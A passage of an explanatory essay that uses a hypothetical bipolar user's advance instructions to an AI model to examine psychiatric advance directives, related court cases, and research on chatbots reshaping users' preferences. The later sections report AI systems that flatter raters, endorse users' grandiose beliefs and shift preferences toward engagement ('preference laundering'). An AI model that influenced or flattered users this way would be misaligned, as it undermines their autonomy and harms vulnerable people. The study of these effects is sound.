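3. A care manager proposes a plan for her treatment. Much of this already exists, because she wrote it with her clinician.
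4. The medical director checks the plan and passes it to the prosecutor, who petitions a civil judge.
5. The judge decides whether Maya has a mental disorder, whether it creates a risk of harm, and whether compulsory care is necessary, likely to work and proportionate.

According to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, which compares German, Dutch and British research, this can take more than four weeks. Official figures for ordinary authorisations suggest a similar delay. In the Dutch health ministry's annual monitor, *Ketenmonitor Wvggz 2023* (2024), an average of 27.7 days passed in first-time cases between the medical director informing the patient and the prosecutor filing the petition. Courts then took just under 13 days to rule.

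A directive should shorten those 40 days, since part of the paperwork is ready and the court is meant to rule within three working days, though it doesn't always do so. A second paper with the same main title, *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, reports interviews with 21 people in the Netherlands who had experience of these documents. A nurse practitioner described a patient whose ruling took longer than three days, even though everyone, including the court, agreed that treatment had to start immediately.

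Maya could lose her savings in much less time than that. If she gets worse quickly, her clinicians can use the emergency route instead. After an independent psychiatrist has examined her, the local mayor can authorise up to three days of compulsory care. But that route requires an immediate threat of serious harm, and she wrote the directive so that nobody would have to wait for one.

By 2023, the Netherlands had had a self-binding law for fifteen years, but few people used it as its designers intended and courts hardly ever enforced it. Prosecutors registered 250 new self-binding directives that year. Judges made about three decisions a month on authorisations based on a directive, or roughly one in 430 of the year's 15,655 decisions on compulsory care. Mayors issued 8,672 emergency measures in the same period. Some directives never need a judge, so these figures don't show that the directives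 fail. A policy expert in the Dutch interviews said that just having one had given some patients enough peace of mind to continue treatment voluntarily.

A draft bill would create a separate, shorter procedure that starts with the patient's own clinician, according to its explanatory notes, Internetconsultatie.nl's *Memorie van toelichting*. Once the prosecutor had filed the petition, staff could begin the treatment described in the directive and continue it for up to three working days while the judge decided. The medical director and prosecutor couldn't change the directive's terms, and the judge could do so only with great restraint, because the patient had trusted her clinicians to follow them.

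The draft may not solve the main problem, because staff would have to confirm both that the patient's chosen signs had appeared and that she met the general legal test for compulsory care, including serious harm. One psychiatrist in the Dutch interviews valued the directive because it would allow treatment before his patient reached that point. The notes partly address this by treating the patient's description as largely filling in the legal criteria. A cautious judge could still insist on seeing the harm first, and the faster procedure would then mostly save time after the harm had occurred.

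Researchers on the Dutch study suggest going further. The patient's trusted person and psychiatrist would apply together, and a judge would hear the patient and decide within 24 hours. That would suit a manic episode much better, though it would give the patient's lawyer very little time to prepare.

### Refusals in Germany and in England and Wales

In Germany, where advance refusals of treatment are binding, a hospital may detain someone because she is dangerous to others and yet have no right to medicate her. Its staff must then care for a patient who may stay ill and locked up for a long time.

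In 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the case of a man in a secure psychiatric hospital who had refused antipsychotic drugs in advance. It held that the state could not medicate him for his own protection if he had been capable of deciding when he signed the refusal, but that his refusal could not rule out treatment necessary to protect other people in the hospital. Maya's alert raises a similar question, since an advance refusal of alerts would be much weaker if her sister were in danger.

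Germany doesn't offer the Dutch kind of self-binding. A patient can consent to treatment in advance, but if she objects at the time of treatment, doctors may proceed only if she meets the ordinary criteria for involuntary treatment. Ruhr University Bochum (2023), reporting on its researchers' work, notes that Germany would first have to create a legal framework for such self-binding.

In England and Wales, an advance refusal of treatment can bind clinicians under the Mental Capacity Act. But if they detain the patient under the Mental Health Act 1983, they can generally treat her mental disorder despite the refusal. Psychiatric refusals have real force only for electroconvulsive therapy and treatment in the community.

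A patient there can also ask in writing for doctors to assess her for detention when certain symptoms appear. Two doctors and a specialist social worker would still have to agree that she needs to be in hospital, though her request may influence their judgement.

The Mental Health Act 2025 gives patients' written wishes more weight without making them fully binding. Health bodies will have to make help available to people who want to write an advance choice document. A clinician will need a compelling reason and a second-opinion doctor's certificate to give a detained patient medication that the patient validly refused in advance. The act became law in October 2025, but the government planned to phase in the reforms over about ten years, so people writing a document now may be relying on provisions that have not started.

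### What happens when a patient or family sues?

Nancy Hargrave, a Vermont woman with schizophrenia, signed a document that appointed a proxy and refused psychiatric medication. A 1998 state law let officials ask a court to override such a document if the patient had been committed, lacked capacity, and had not improved significantly after the document had been followed for 45 days. Officials had no comparable procedure for patients with physical illnesses.

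In *Hargrave v. Vermont* (2003), a federal appeals court held that Vermont's law violated the Americans with Disabilities Act by discriminating against people with mental illness. Vermont argued that committed patients were dangerous. The court replied that the exception Vermont relied on covered only danger to others, and that many committed patients endangered only themselves.

This ruling is the closest a court has come to addressing the complaint that Gloeckler and colleagues make about unequal rules. It binds federal courts only in Vermont, New York and Connecticut. Because it is based on equal treatment, a state might satisfy it by making everyone's directives equally easy to override.

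Other claimants have sought compensation for treatment that they or a relative had refused. American courts were slow to award it, partly because they were reluctant to treat being alive as an injury. In *Anderson v. St. Francis–St. George Hospital* (1996), a nurse had revived an 82-year-old man who had asked not to be resuscitated. He soon had a stroke that left him partly paralysed. The Ohio Supreme Court refused to recognise a claim for "wrongful living" and would have allowed damages only for harm that the resuscitation itself had caused.

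*Doctors Hospital of Augusta v. Alicea* (2016) made it harder for hospitals to avoid such claims. A 91-year-old woman in Georgia had made her granddaughter, Jacqueline Alicea, her proxy, and Alicea told staff not to use a ventilator without asking her. A surgeon ordered one without phoning her, and later said he hadn't wanted to frighten her so early in the morning. The hospital claimed immunity under a statute that protects clinicians who rely in good faith on a proxy's decision. The Georgia Supreme Court held that the statute didn't cover a surgeon who had acted on his own judgement and ignored hers. The court let her claim proceed, and the parties settled before trial.

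Juries have since upheld some such claims. In 2019 a Montana jury awarded Rodney Knoepfle about $409,000 after hospital staff revived him despite his do-not-resuscitate order. Roughly half was for his later medical costs and the rest was for suffering.

Brenda Grant wrote a living will because she feared indignity more than death. After she had a stroke, the George Eliot Hospital in Warwickshire, England, mislaid the document, and staff fed her through a tube for 22 months. The hospital settled with her family for £45,000 in 2017.

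All these people complained that someone had done something they or a relative had refused. Maya's purchase block might produce the opposite complaint, that her assistant let her do what she had asked it to prevent. *Calvert v. William Hill* (2008) is a better guide to that kind of complaint.

Graham Calvert, a greyhound trainer, asked the bookmaker William Hill in 2006 to bar him from telephone betting for six months. Staff agreed but never applied the ban, and he went on to lose about £2 million. The High Court held that the company had no general duty to protect problem gamblers from their own gambling, but that it had taken on a duty to bar Calvert when it agreed to his request, and had broken that duty.

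Calvert still lost, and the Court of Appeal upheld the result. The judges concluded that if William Hill had turned him away, he would probably have ruined himself with other bookmakers. They also declined to interpret a promise about one company's telephone service as a promise to stop him gambling.

The first half of that ruling helps Maya, because an AI company that offered her a lock and then failed to apply it might owe her something even if no statute mentions such locks. The second half would be a serious obstacle. She can spend money without her assistant, and a company could argue that she would have done so. Since 2020, licensed online gambling operators in Britain have had to join Gamstop, a single self-exclusion register, which makes it harder for excluded gamblers to switch to another operator. If chatbot companies shared a register, they would find it harder to argue that the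 user would have gone elsewhere.

### What goes wrong in hospitals

Most failures to follow advance instructions never reach a court. A psychologist in the Dutch interviews recalled a patient whose directive asked for medication as soon as she was admitted. The outpatient team didn't tell the ward about it until a week later, so she spent that week without the treatment she had chosen. Longer waits may slow such patients' recovery.

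The three-country comparison found the same problem in Germany and the United Kingdom. Police, social workers and emergency staff involved in an admission may not know that directives exist or how to look for one. Even specialists can be unaware of them. One Dutch patient who had recently written a self-binding directive said that staff had presented such directives as new, although the law had provided for them since 2008.

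Staff who find the document still have to decide whether it applies yet. Another patient's sister phoned to say things were going badly, but the clinicians told her they had seen the patient the day before and noticed nothing wrong. Within a few weeks it was clear that the sister, who had been present during an earlier episode, was right. Maya's sister could easily get the same response if she called a clinic about an alert from an AI system. A directive might therefore need to name the people whose warnings count, as well as the warning signs.

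Vague wording makes this harder. A patient whose directive allowed "a bit of excitement" admitted that it was difficult to tell when normal excitement became the start of mania. Very precise instructions can also fail, because the crisis may take an unexpected form or the chosen drug may be unavailable. German professionals worried more about this inflexibility than their Dutch and British colleagues, probably because German law gives them less room to depart from the document.

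Some instructions are impossible to follow because the hospital is full. In 2021 there were 1.30 psychiatric beds per 1,000 people in Germany, 0.79 in the Netherlands and 0.34 in the United Kingdom. Shortages were a more prominent concern in the two countries with fewer beds. Admitting a patient early under her directive may also be unfair, because she may take a bed needed by someone who is already much more ill.

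Other directives request treatment that a good clinician would refuse to give. One man asked in his directive for biperiden instead of an antipsychotic to treat his psychosis. Biperiden only relieves the side effects of antipsychotics, so staff probably had a sound reason not to comply. He concluded that they were withholding it to save money, and said that after twenty years he was finished with psychiatrists. If someone had explained this when he wrote the directive, he might at least not have expected staff to follow it.

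Despite all this, most people in these studies favoured self-binding directives. The Dutch study included only seven patients, all of whom had a directive. It recruited them through professionals who had helped with directives, so it probably missed people who had considered one and decided against it. The study is better evidence of which problems can occur than of how common they are.

### How often do people write them, and do staff comply?

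In *Psychiatric Advance Directives Among Public Mental Health Consumers in Five U.S. Cities* (2006), Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 outpatients. Depending on the city, 4% to 13% had completed a directive, but 66% to 77% said they would want one if they had help. Richard Morriss and colleagues surveyed people with bipolar disorder in England and Wales and reported in 2017 that about 10% had made an advance refusal of treatment. Low completion therefore seems to be due more to a lack of awareness and support than to a lack of interest.

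Debra Srebnik and Joan Russo followed people in Washington State who had written psychiatric advance directives. *Use of Psychiatric Advance Directives During Psychiatric Crisis Events* (2008) reported that staff consulted the directive in only about a fifth of crises, and were more likely to do so if the patient had appointed a proxy. Their earlier paper, *Consistency of Psychiatric Crisis Care with Advance Directive Instructions* (2007), found that care matched about two-thirds of the instructions. Much of that agreement must have been coincidence, since staff usually hadn't read the directives. People tend to ask for treatment that clinicians would have offered anyway, so a high match rate is weak evidence that directives constrain anyone.

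If one patient in ten has written a directive and staff consult one in five of those, staff consult a directive in about 2% of crises. This suggests that directives rarely have any influence.

Doctors who have read a directive may still not follow it. For *Overriding Psychiatric Advance Directives* (2007), Swanson and colleagues gave 164 psychiatrists a hypothetical case in which a patient had used a valid directive to refuse hospitalization and medication. Nearly half (47%) said they would override it. Psychiatrists may act differently in real cases, but this is a high rate of overriding for a document that patients may think of as a guarantee.

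Storage is the easiest of these problems to fix. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum recommend storing instructions in a digital system that complies with data protection law. Most of the eleven jurisdictions have no register, while Scotland and Virginia have voluntary ones and India requires people to register psychiatric directives with a review board. A register would have helped the Dutch patient who waited a week, but it would not stop the psychiatrists who would treat a patient despite reading a refusal.

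### Who would have to follow Maya's instructions?

Maya's assistant has one clear advantage over a hospital, because it already has her instructions and can check them whenever she writes. But her doctor and any other chatbot she opens don't have access to them. Unless Maya has told her sister about the instructions, her sister may dismiss the alert as spam.

Maya's legal position is weaker. Neither Washington's statute nor the other laws on directives require a software company to keep a purchase block in place. Her best argument would be that the company accepted a specific request and then failed to carry it out, which partly worked for Calvert. That argument would be much stronger if the company had confirmed the block in writing, with its dates and limits, than if Maya had typed her wishes into an ordinary conversation and the assistant had agreed.

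She would also need to show what the failure cost her. She might be able to prove from the assistant's records that it let the £6,000 order through, but a court would still ask whether she would have bought the equipment some other way. Also setting up a block at her bank would protect her money better than claiming compensation afterwards, and it would make it harder for the company to argue that its failure made no difference.

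## Which wishes count when the AI itself changed them?

Another advantage of a block at Maya's bank is that the bank, unlike her assistant, doesn't talk to her every night. Suppose she stays well all summer and often chats with the assistant about prayer and purpose, and it always answers warmly. By September she has come to believe that her mission was real after all, and she calmly asks the assistant to lift the ban on discussing the mission. She is sleeping normally and would pass any test of capacity, so the usual rules on revocation would let her cancel the ban.

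Lifting the ban could win the assistant's company back some of Maya's busiest hours, so the company may have helped to create the wish it benefits from. This differs from mania, which can distort a wish but cannot benefit from the result. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls it "preference laundering" when long interaction turns a system's own objectives into its user's preferences. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, if training favours replies that keep people talking.

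The assistant could also have influenced Maya earlier. If it helped draft the instructions in March, it may have steered her towards giving it more power over her affairs than she would have chosen alone.

### Whose scores should the AI use?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this problem. Most methods for training AI assume that a person has one fixed reward function, a rule that scores whatever the AI might do. In the paper's model, the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

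Let r(θ, t) be the score that someone in state θ would give to what happens at time t. A person may score the same event differently in their starting state (θ₀) than in their state at time t (θₜ), so the AI's designers have to decide which score it should use.

The paper's opening example closely resembles an advance directive. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. In one version, the assistant has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up truly content, in a way that might have horrified her when she gave the original instruction.

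Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing whose scores count. An invented case shows how the rules differ. Daniel's AI assistant picks the videos he watches in the evening. If it leaves his tastes alone, his present self and the self he might become would both give each month a 6. If it feeds him angry political clips until he loves them, his present self would give each month a 2, and the self he might become would give it a 9. The AI plans for a year, and the clips would change his tastes after the first month. His tastes would have stayed the same without the AI.

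Under the initial-self rule, leaving Daniel's tastes alone scores 72 (12 × 6) and changing them scores 24 (12 × 2), so the AI leaves them alone. Under the current-self rule, the clips score 2 for the first month and 9 for each of the other eleven, a total of 101, so the AI changes him. The final-self rule favours the change even more, because the converted Daniel looks back and gives the first month a 9 too, for a total of 108.

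Now suppose the assistant introduces him to jazz. It sounds strange to him at first, so he would now rate each month a 5, but he would come to love it and rate each month a 9. Most people would welcome a change like that.

| Rule | What the AI tries to maximise | Angry clips | Jazz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial self | Σ r(θ₀, t) | Leave | Leave |
| Current self | Σ r(θₜ, t) | Change | Change |
| Final self | Σ r(θₙ, t), where n is the last step | Change | Change |
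| Self without the AI | Σ r(θ, t), using the θ the person would have had at each time without the AI | Leave | Leave |
| Current self, no influence | Σ r(θₜ, t), provided θ develops as it would have without the AI | Leave | Leave |
| Next step only | r(θₜ, t) for the present step | Leave | Leave |
| Chosen self | Σ r(θ′, t), for one state θ′ that someone has picked as the right one | Depends on θ′ | Depends on θ′ |
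| Every self | No θ may give the result a lower total than it would give to the AI doing nothing | Leave | Leave |

The every-self rule protects Daniel from the clips, but it also blocks jazz, because his present self would lose one point a month. None of the rules treats the two cases differently unless someone picks a different "right" self for each, which means deciding the answer before applying the rule.

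Carroll and colleagues find that each of the eight rules either permits influence that people would object to or is so cautious that the AI may do nothing. An AI that plans only one step ahead, for instance, is still rewarded for clickbait, which pleases people now and disappoints them later. Planning further ahead gives it other incentives to influence people. Under the current-self rule, Daniel's assistant would leave him alone if it planned for two months (12 against 11) but not for three (18 against 20).

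Even the initial-self rule can cause harm. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that judges outcomes by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became. Similarly, if Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the AI learns his preferences, it will keep showing him more and pull him back if he starts to recover.

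Existing systems come close to some of these rules. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that learn from clicks roughly follow the current-self rule. The standard way to train chatbots uses people's ratings of finished answers. This is closer to the final-self rule, and it can reward a chatbot for flattering the rater or hiding information.

Carroll and colleagues' most troubling result comes from comparing two cases. In the first, Bob doesn't want conspiracy theories, but an AI can turn him into someone who does. In the second, Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she resents now but will be glad of once she has energy. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but the two cases have identical scores, so no rule based only on the scores can do both. Distinguishing them requires information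 from outside the model, such as whether the conspiracy theories are true or whether Diana asked for a trainer.

### Can a directive choose the rule?

An advance directive can settle which self's scores count in one part of a person's life. With the clause "even if I object", Maya tells the assistant to use her March self's scores. If she could cancel her instructions at any moment, her current self would decide. If a hospital could treat her and ask for her verdict after recovery, a later self would decide. A clause that applied only if she agreed in both March and October would resemble the every-self rule, and would not help her in the crisis she was planning for.

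Letting Maya sign a directive in advance is attractive because she has a better claim to choose than a company does. It works fairly well against mania, since she can sign while she is well. But the assistant may be present when she signs. Suppose it has spent the winter telling her how well it understands her, and she then makes it the sole judge of when her directive applies. Even if it later follows that instruction perfectly, it will be carrying out a choice it helped produce.

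Asking her to renew the directive every year might not expose this. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about retraining an AI on a person's latest preferences, since someone the AI has already changed may ask to stay that way. But if her March directive were permanent, it would stop her from acting on her September faith even if that faith came from months of reading and conversations with friends, a change she was entitled to make.

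People's answers also vary when nobody is trying to influence them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney (*Moral Change or Noise?*, 2025). The patients differed in features such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past drinking. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks, answers to the repeated cases changed 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs.

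Some participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have been tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which, so an AI that learned only from those choices would have no basis for deciding whether to follow the change or ignore it.

Asking more than once helps with random variation. If one in ten of Maya's answers doesn't reflect her view, and her errors are independent, the majority of three answers will be wrong only about 3% of the time. But repetition doesn't correct for steady influence, because if the assistant has changed her view, she will give the changed answer all three times.

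A directive therefore moves much of the problem to the moment of signing. This is still an improvement, because one afternoon is easier to protect from influence than a whole year, and waiting periods and human witnesses can help. The directive also settles the rule before anyone knows which of her later wishes will be profitable.

### How far can chatbots move people?

This question would matter little if chatbots could barely change anyone's mind. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested hidden and open persuasion in one experiment. First, 3,160 registered US voters spent four weeks getting used to a general-purpose chatbot built for the study. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their existing view on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered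 a natural opening. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and one of them then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly 0 to 0.069), or about 1 percentage point in a hypothetical vote. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points, although the researchers measured this effect straight afterwards, before it could fade.

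The hidden version had few chances to work. The subject never came up for 40% of that group, even though after five weeks the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. In a separate test, they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that had similar instructions to persuade. Participants' views moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

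This is good evidence against the fear that a chatbot could quietly change millions of people's minds about something they rarely discuss. It is less reassuring for Maya, who brings up prayer and purpose several nights a week and so gives her assistant many chances to change her mind.

Chatbots can be very persuasive once a conversation is under way. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite competitive debaters across 18,978 conversations. On a 100-point scale of agreement with a policy, the debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When the researchers limited an AI to human message length and typing speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. This suggests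 AI's advantage comes largely from how much information it can deliver.

Two smaller studies looked at moral views, which are closer to what an advance directive protects. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with a chatbot that argued either from fixed moral rules or from the best overall consequences. Afterwards, each group leaned towards its own chatbot's principles, and the groups differed by 0.90 to 0.98 standard deviations. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 to 0.73. These effects are large, but participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

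In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. Average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1 in the first case and rose from 3.2 to 4.4 in the second, and the changes lasted at least two weeks. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway, which would look like persuasion here. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that exclude this explanation, but choosing the direction of the chatbot's argument at random would have been a better safeguard. Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as a neutral one, which suggests that they didn't notice its purpose.

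Asking users what they believe may also miss influence on what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations raised the share of people signing a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, but the effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61% of people picked a sponsored book after a chatbot tried to persuade them, compared with 22% in the condition closest to an ordinary choice and 20% expected by chance. A chatbot could therefore put pressure on Maya's purchase block without ever arguing against it.

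### When users hand over the decision

A chatbot can influence people without arguing for anything if they simply adopt its answers, which Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes their three experiments, in which 1,372 people could consult an AI while answering questions designed to have a tempting wrong answer. Faulty advice made people less accurate than having no AI, yet consulting the AI made them more confident even when its answers misled them.

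*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with access to mostly wrong AI advice said "I don't know" less often, and that their answers were more often wrong but they felt surer of them. Paying them for accuracy partly corrected this, so they could still use their own judgement when they had a reason to. Someone deciding how much authority to give an AI over their future also has a strong reason to use their own judgement, but the harm may seem too distant to motivate them.

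The best evidence from everyday use comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). The paper analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude, looking for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, value judgements that weren't really their own, or actions that didn't fit their values. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort a user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

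The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. In some conversations the assistant endorsed users' grandiose spiritual identities with replies such as "CONFIRMED", which is what Maya's ban is meant to prevent. Other users sent personal messages that the assistant had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

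Users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Approval in the moment is therefore poor evidence that an AI's influence was good for someone, and a company that trains on such ratings may make harmful influence more common.

### Can anyone tell growth from manipulation?

There are three common ways to test whether a change of mind was legitimate: how it came about, whether the person endorses it later, and whether they approved that kind of change beforehand.

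Franklin, Ashton and colleagues argue in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) that people have preferences about how their preferences form. Someone might be happy to come to love opera through lessons but not through subliminal messages. On one account they discuss, influence is manipulative if it doesn't engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. A major advantage of this test is that it doesn't depend on whether the person approves, before or after the change, so the way Bob became a conspiracy theorist can count as manipulative even if he is now delighted with the result.

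The test is harder to apply to a chatbot that persuades with information, because every statement may be accurate while the selection is badly one-sided. The test also gives little guidance on how much influence is too much. The hidden persuasion in the Velez experiment would fail it because the chatbot concealed its purpose, yet that persuasion hardly influenced anyone. The open conversation would come much closer to passing, and it influenced people ten times as much. Teng's study also shows why users can't be expected to apply the test themselves. An outside auditor with the system's instructions and chat records would have a better chance of doing so.

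Relying on later endorsement seems more respectful, because it lets the person decide. It explains why learning to love jazz is fine, and the regret in Sharma's study is good evidence that something went wrong. But successful manipulation also makes people endorse the result. Daniel later gives the angry clips a 9, the same score he gives jazz. So regret should count heavily against an influence, while approval should count only a little in its favour. Approval would mean more if the person gave it after learning exactly what the AI had done and spending some time away from it. Two weeks may not be enough, since the effects in both moral studies lasted at least that long.

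Under the remaining test, people decide in advance which kinds of influence they accept. Maya could let her assistant argue her out of reckless spending, but not change her opinion of her sister. Some people would refuse all influence. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence its users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions.

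If Diana chose to have a trainer and Bob never asked for conspiracy theories, prior approval is a plausible reason to treat them differently. But people can't approve a change they haven't imagined, so strictly requiring prior approval would rule out much of what makes new experiences valuable. The approval may also be a product of earlier influence. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak preference about what to prefer shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. They also note that some people feel their true preferences emerge when they are emotional, and the Bipolar UK respondent who enjoyed being manic might agree.

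Parents, friends, books and advertisements shape everyone's wishes, so a sceptic could conclude that there is no real distinction here. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that influence is unavoidable but propose several limits that apply together. The AI should avoid setting a person's short-term wants against their deeper values, and should leave them able to endorse what happened when they look back later. It should not make their factual beliefs less accurate, and when it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

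The remaining limit is an influence budget, which restricts how far the person's expected preferences with the AI may be from those expected under some baseline, such as very little AI involvement. It caps both the distance at any single step and the total over time. This allows gradual change, so it is less restrictive than the every-self rule, which Kanwal and Tran criticise for usually recommending inaction.

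Combining the limits makes sense because each covers a weakness in another. A manipulated user may endorse the result, but the manipulation may still have used false claims or changed their preferences too quickly. The proposal is still far from a working safeguard, because Kanwal and Tran don't say how large the budget should be or how to measure a person's preferences, and they accept that different settings need different baselines. A budget large enough to let Daniel discover jazz might also let the AI turn him into a fan of angry clips.

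Philosophers may never agree on a general test, but Maya's request needs an answer in September. One practical approach is to demand more evidence when the AI company gains from the change. English courts do something similar when someone makes a gift to an adviser they trusted and ordinary motives don't readily explain it. The court may then presume undue influence unless the adviser shows that the giver decided freely.

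In Maya's case, this would put the burden on the company, which has the records of what its assistant told her all summer. If the records show that the assistant repeatedly praised her mission, the company shouldn't lift the ban until she has discussed her request with someone who has no stake in the answer. If they show that her faith grew mainly through her church and the assistant only answered questions about service times, the company should do as she asks.

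## Can a person legally refuse AI involvement in decisions about them?

Maya would have less need to prove what her assistant did to her beliefs if she could keep AI out of certain decisions. No law gives her a general right to do that. Existing rights mostly cover serious decisions that a computer makes alone, and they differ in whether one refusal is enough or she has to object each time.

| Law, as of December 2026 | What triggers it | What the person can demand | Main exceptions | Once or each time? |
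|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU privacy law, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | That nobody makes it; if an exception applies, a human review | Contract, authorising law, explicit consent | Refusal is the default, but she must request each review |
| UK privacy law, Articles 22A–22D | The same kind of decision | Information, a human review and a chance to contest | A prior ban remains only for sensitive data, such as health | Each time |
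| California's rules, from January 2027 | Technology replaces human judgement about loans, housing, education, work or health care | Notice, an opt-out and an explanation | Firms that offer a human appeal; some hiring and pay decisions | Once per business |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulative AI that causes or is likely to cause significant harm | Only that a regulator look at her complaint | Influence below the harm threshold | Applies automatically |

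### What Article 22 forbids

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) settled how far the law's Article 22 reaches. A lender had turned down a woman in Germany after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The agency described its method in broad terms, kept the factors and their weights secret, and said its clients made the actual decisions.

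If that defence had worked, she could not have found out how the score was calculated, because the lender didn't know either. The court held that the score itself is a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time.

The same reasoning could apply to Maya. Suppose her assistant rates the chance that she is manic, and her bank freezes her card whenever the rating passes 80%. The rating would probably count as the decision, so the AI company couldn't avoid Article 22 by arguing that the bank made the decision.

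The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, so people in the EU don't need to file a refusal in advance. But if an automated decision is necessary for a contract, a person can't block it in advance. She can only contest the result afterwards, give her side and ask for a human to step in. A state can also authorise automated decisions by law if the law includes similar safeguards.

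Article 22 doesn't cover decisions in which AI only advises. If a bank employee studies the score alongside other evidence and sometimes disagrees with it, the decision is not solely automated. The GDPR's most absolute veto is over direct marketing. Anyone can tell a company to stop using their data for it, including for the profiling behind it, and the company must stop for good.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would shift the article away from a prohibition, and many member states had similar doubts. The Council of the EU's April explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), restored the prohibition but made the contract exception easier to use by letting a company rely on it even if a human could have made the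 decision. A May draft from the Council of the EU (2026) added that a company with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one.

The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October, but Duball reported on 23 November in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* that talks with the European Parliament had not begun. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies.

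### Britain and California

Britain loosened its version on 5 February 2026, when new Articles 22A–22D replaced Article 22 in UK law. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A British lender can now let software reject an applicant without first finding an exception, but it must tell her about the decision and give her a way to challenge it before a human. The stricter rule still applies to significant decisions based even partly on special category data, which includes health data, as Chambers' *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* explains. Maya's alert would fall under that rule if it affected her seriously enough, but most loan refusals would not.

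California comes closer to a veto that people can exercise in advance. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Human review exempts a decision only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result.

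California's regulations require businesses to tell people before using automated technology to make significant decisions about them, and to offer at least two ways to opt out. If someone opts out before the business starts processing their data this way, it must not start. The business must also offer a single opt-out that covers all such decisions. People can't use these rights yet because businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply, according to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

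A business can also avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. People in California would then have a right to review, much like Britain's, instead of a right to refuse. According to National Law Review, California's rules don't cover targeted advertising by itself, so they wouldn't apply to most of the commercial persuasion a chatbot might attempt.

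Refusing every business separately takes a lot of work. California recognises a browser signal that opts a person out of the sale and sharing of their data on every site they visit, but the signal doesn't cover automated decisions. A person can appoint an authorised agent to send the requests for them, but the agent must be a human or a business. Maya could appoint her sister, or a company that runs an AI system, but not the AI system itself.

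### The European ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Act also bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic circumstances, with a similar harm requirement. Maya's bipolar disorder might well count as a disability.

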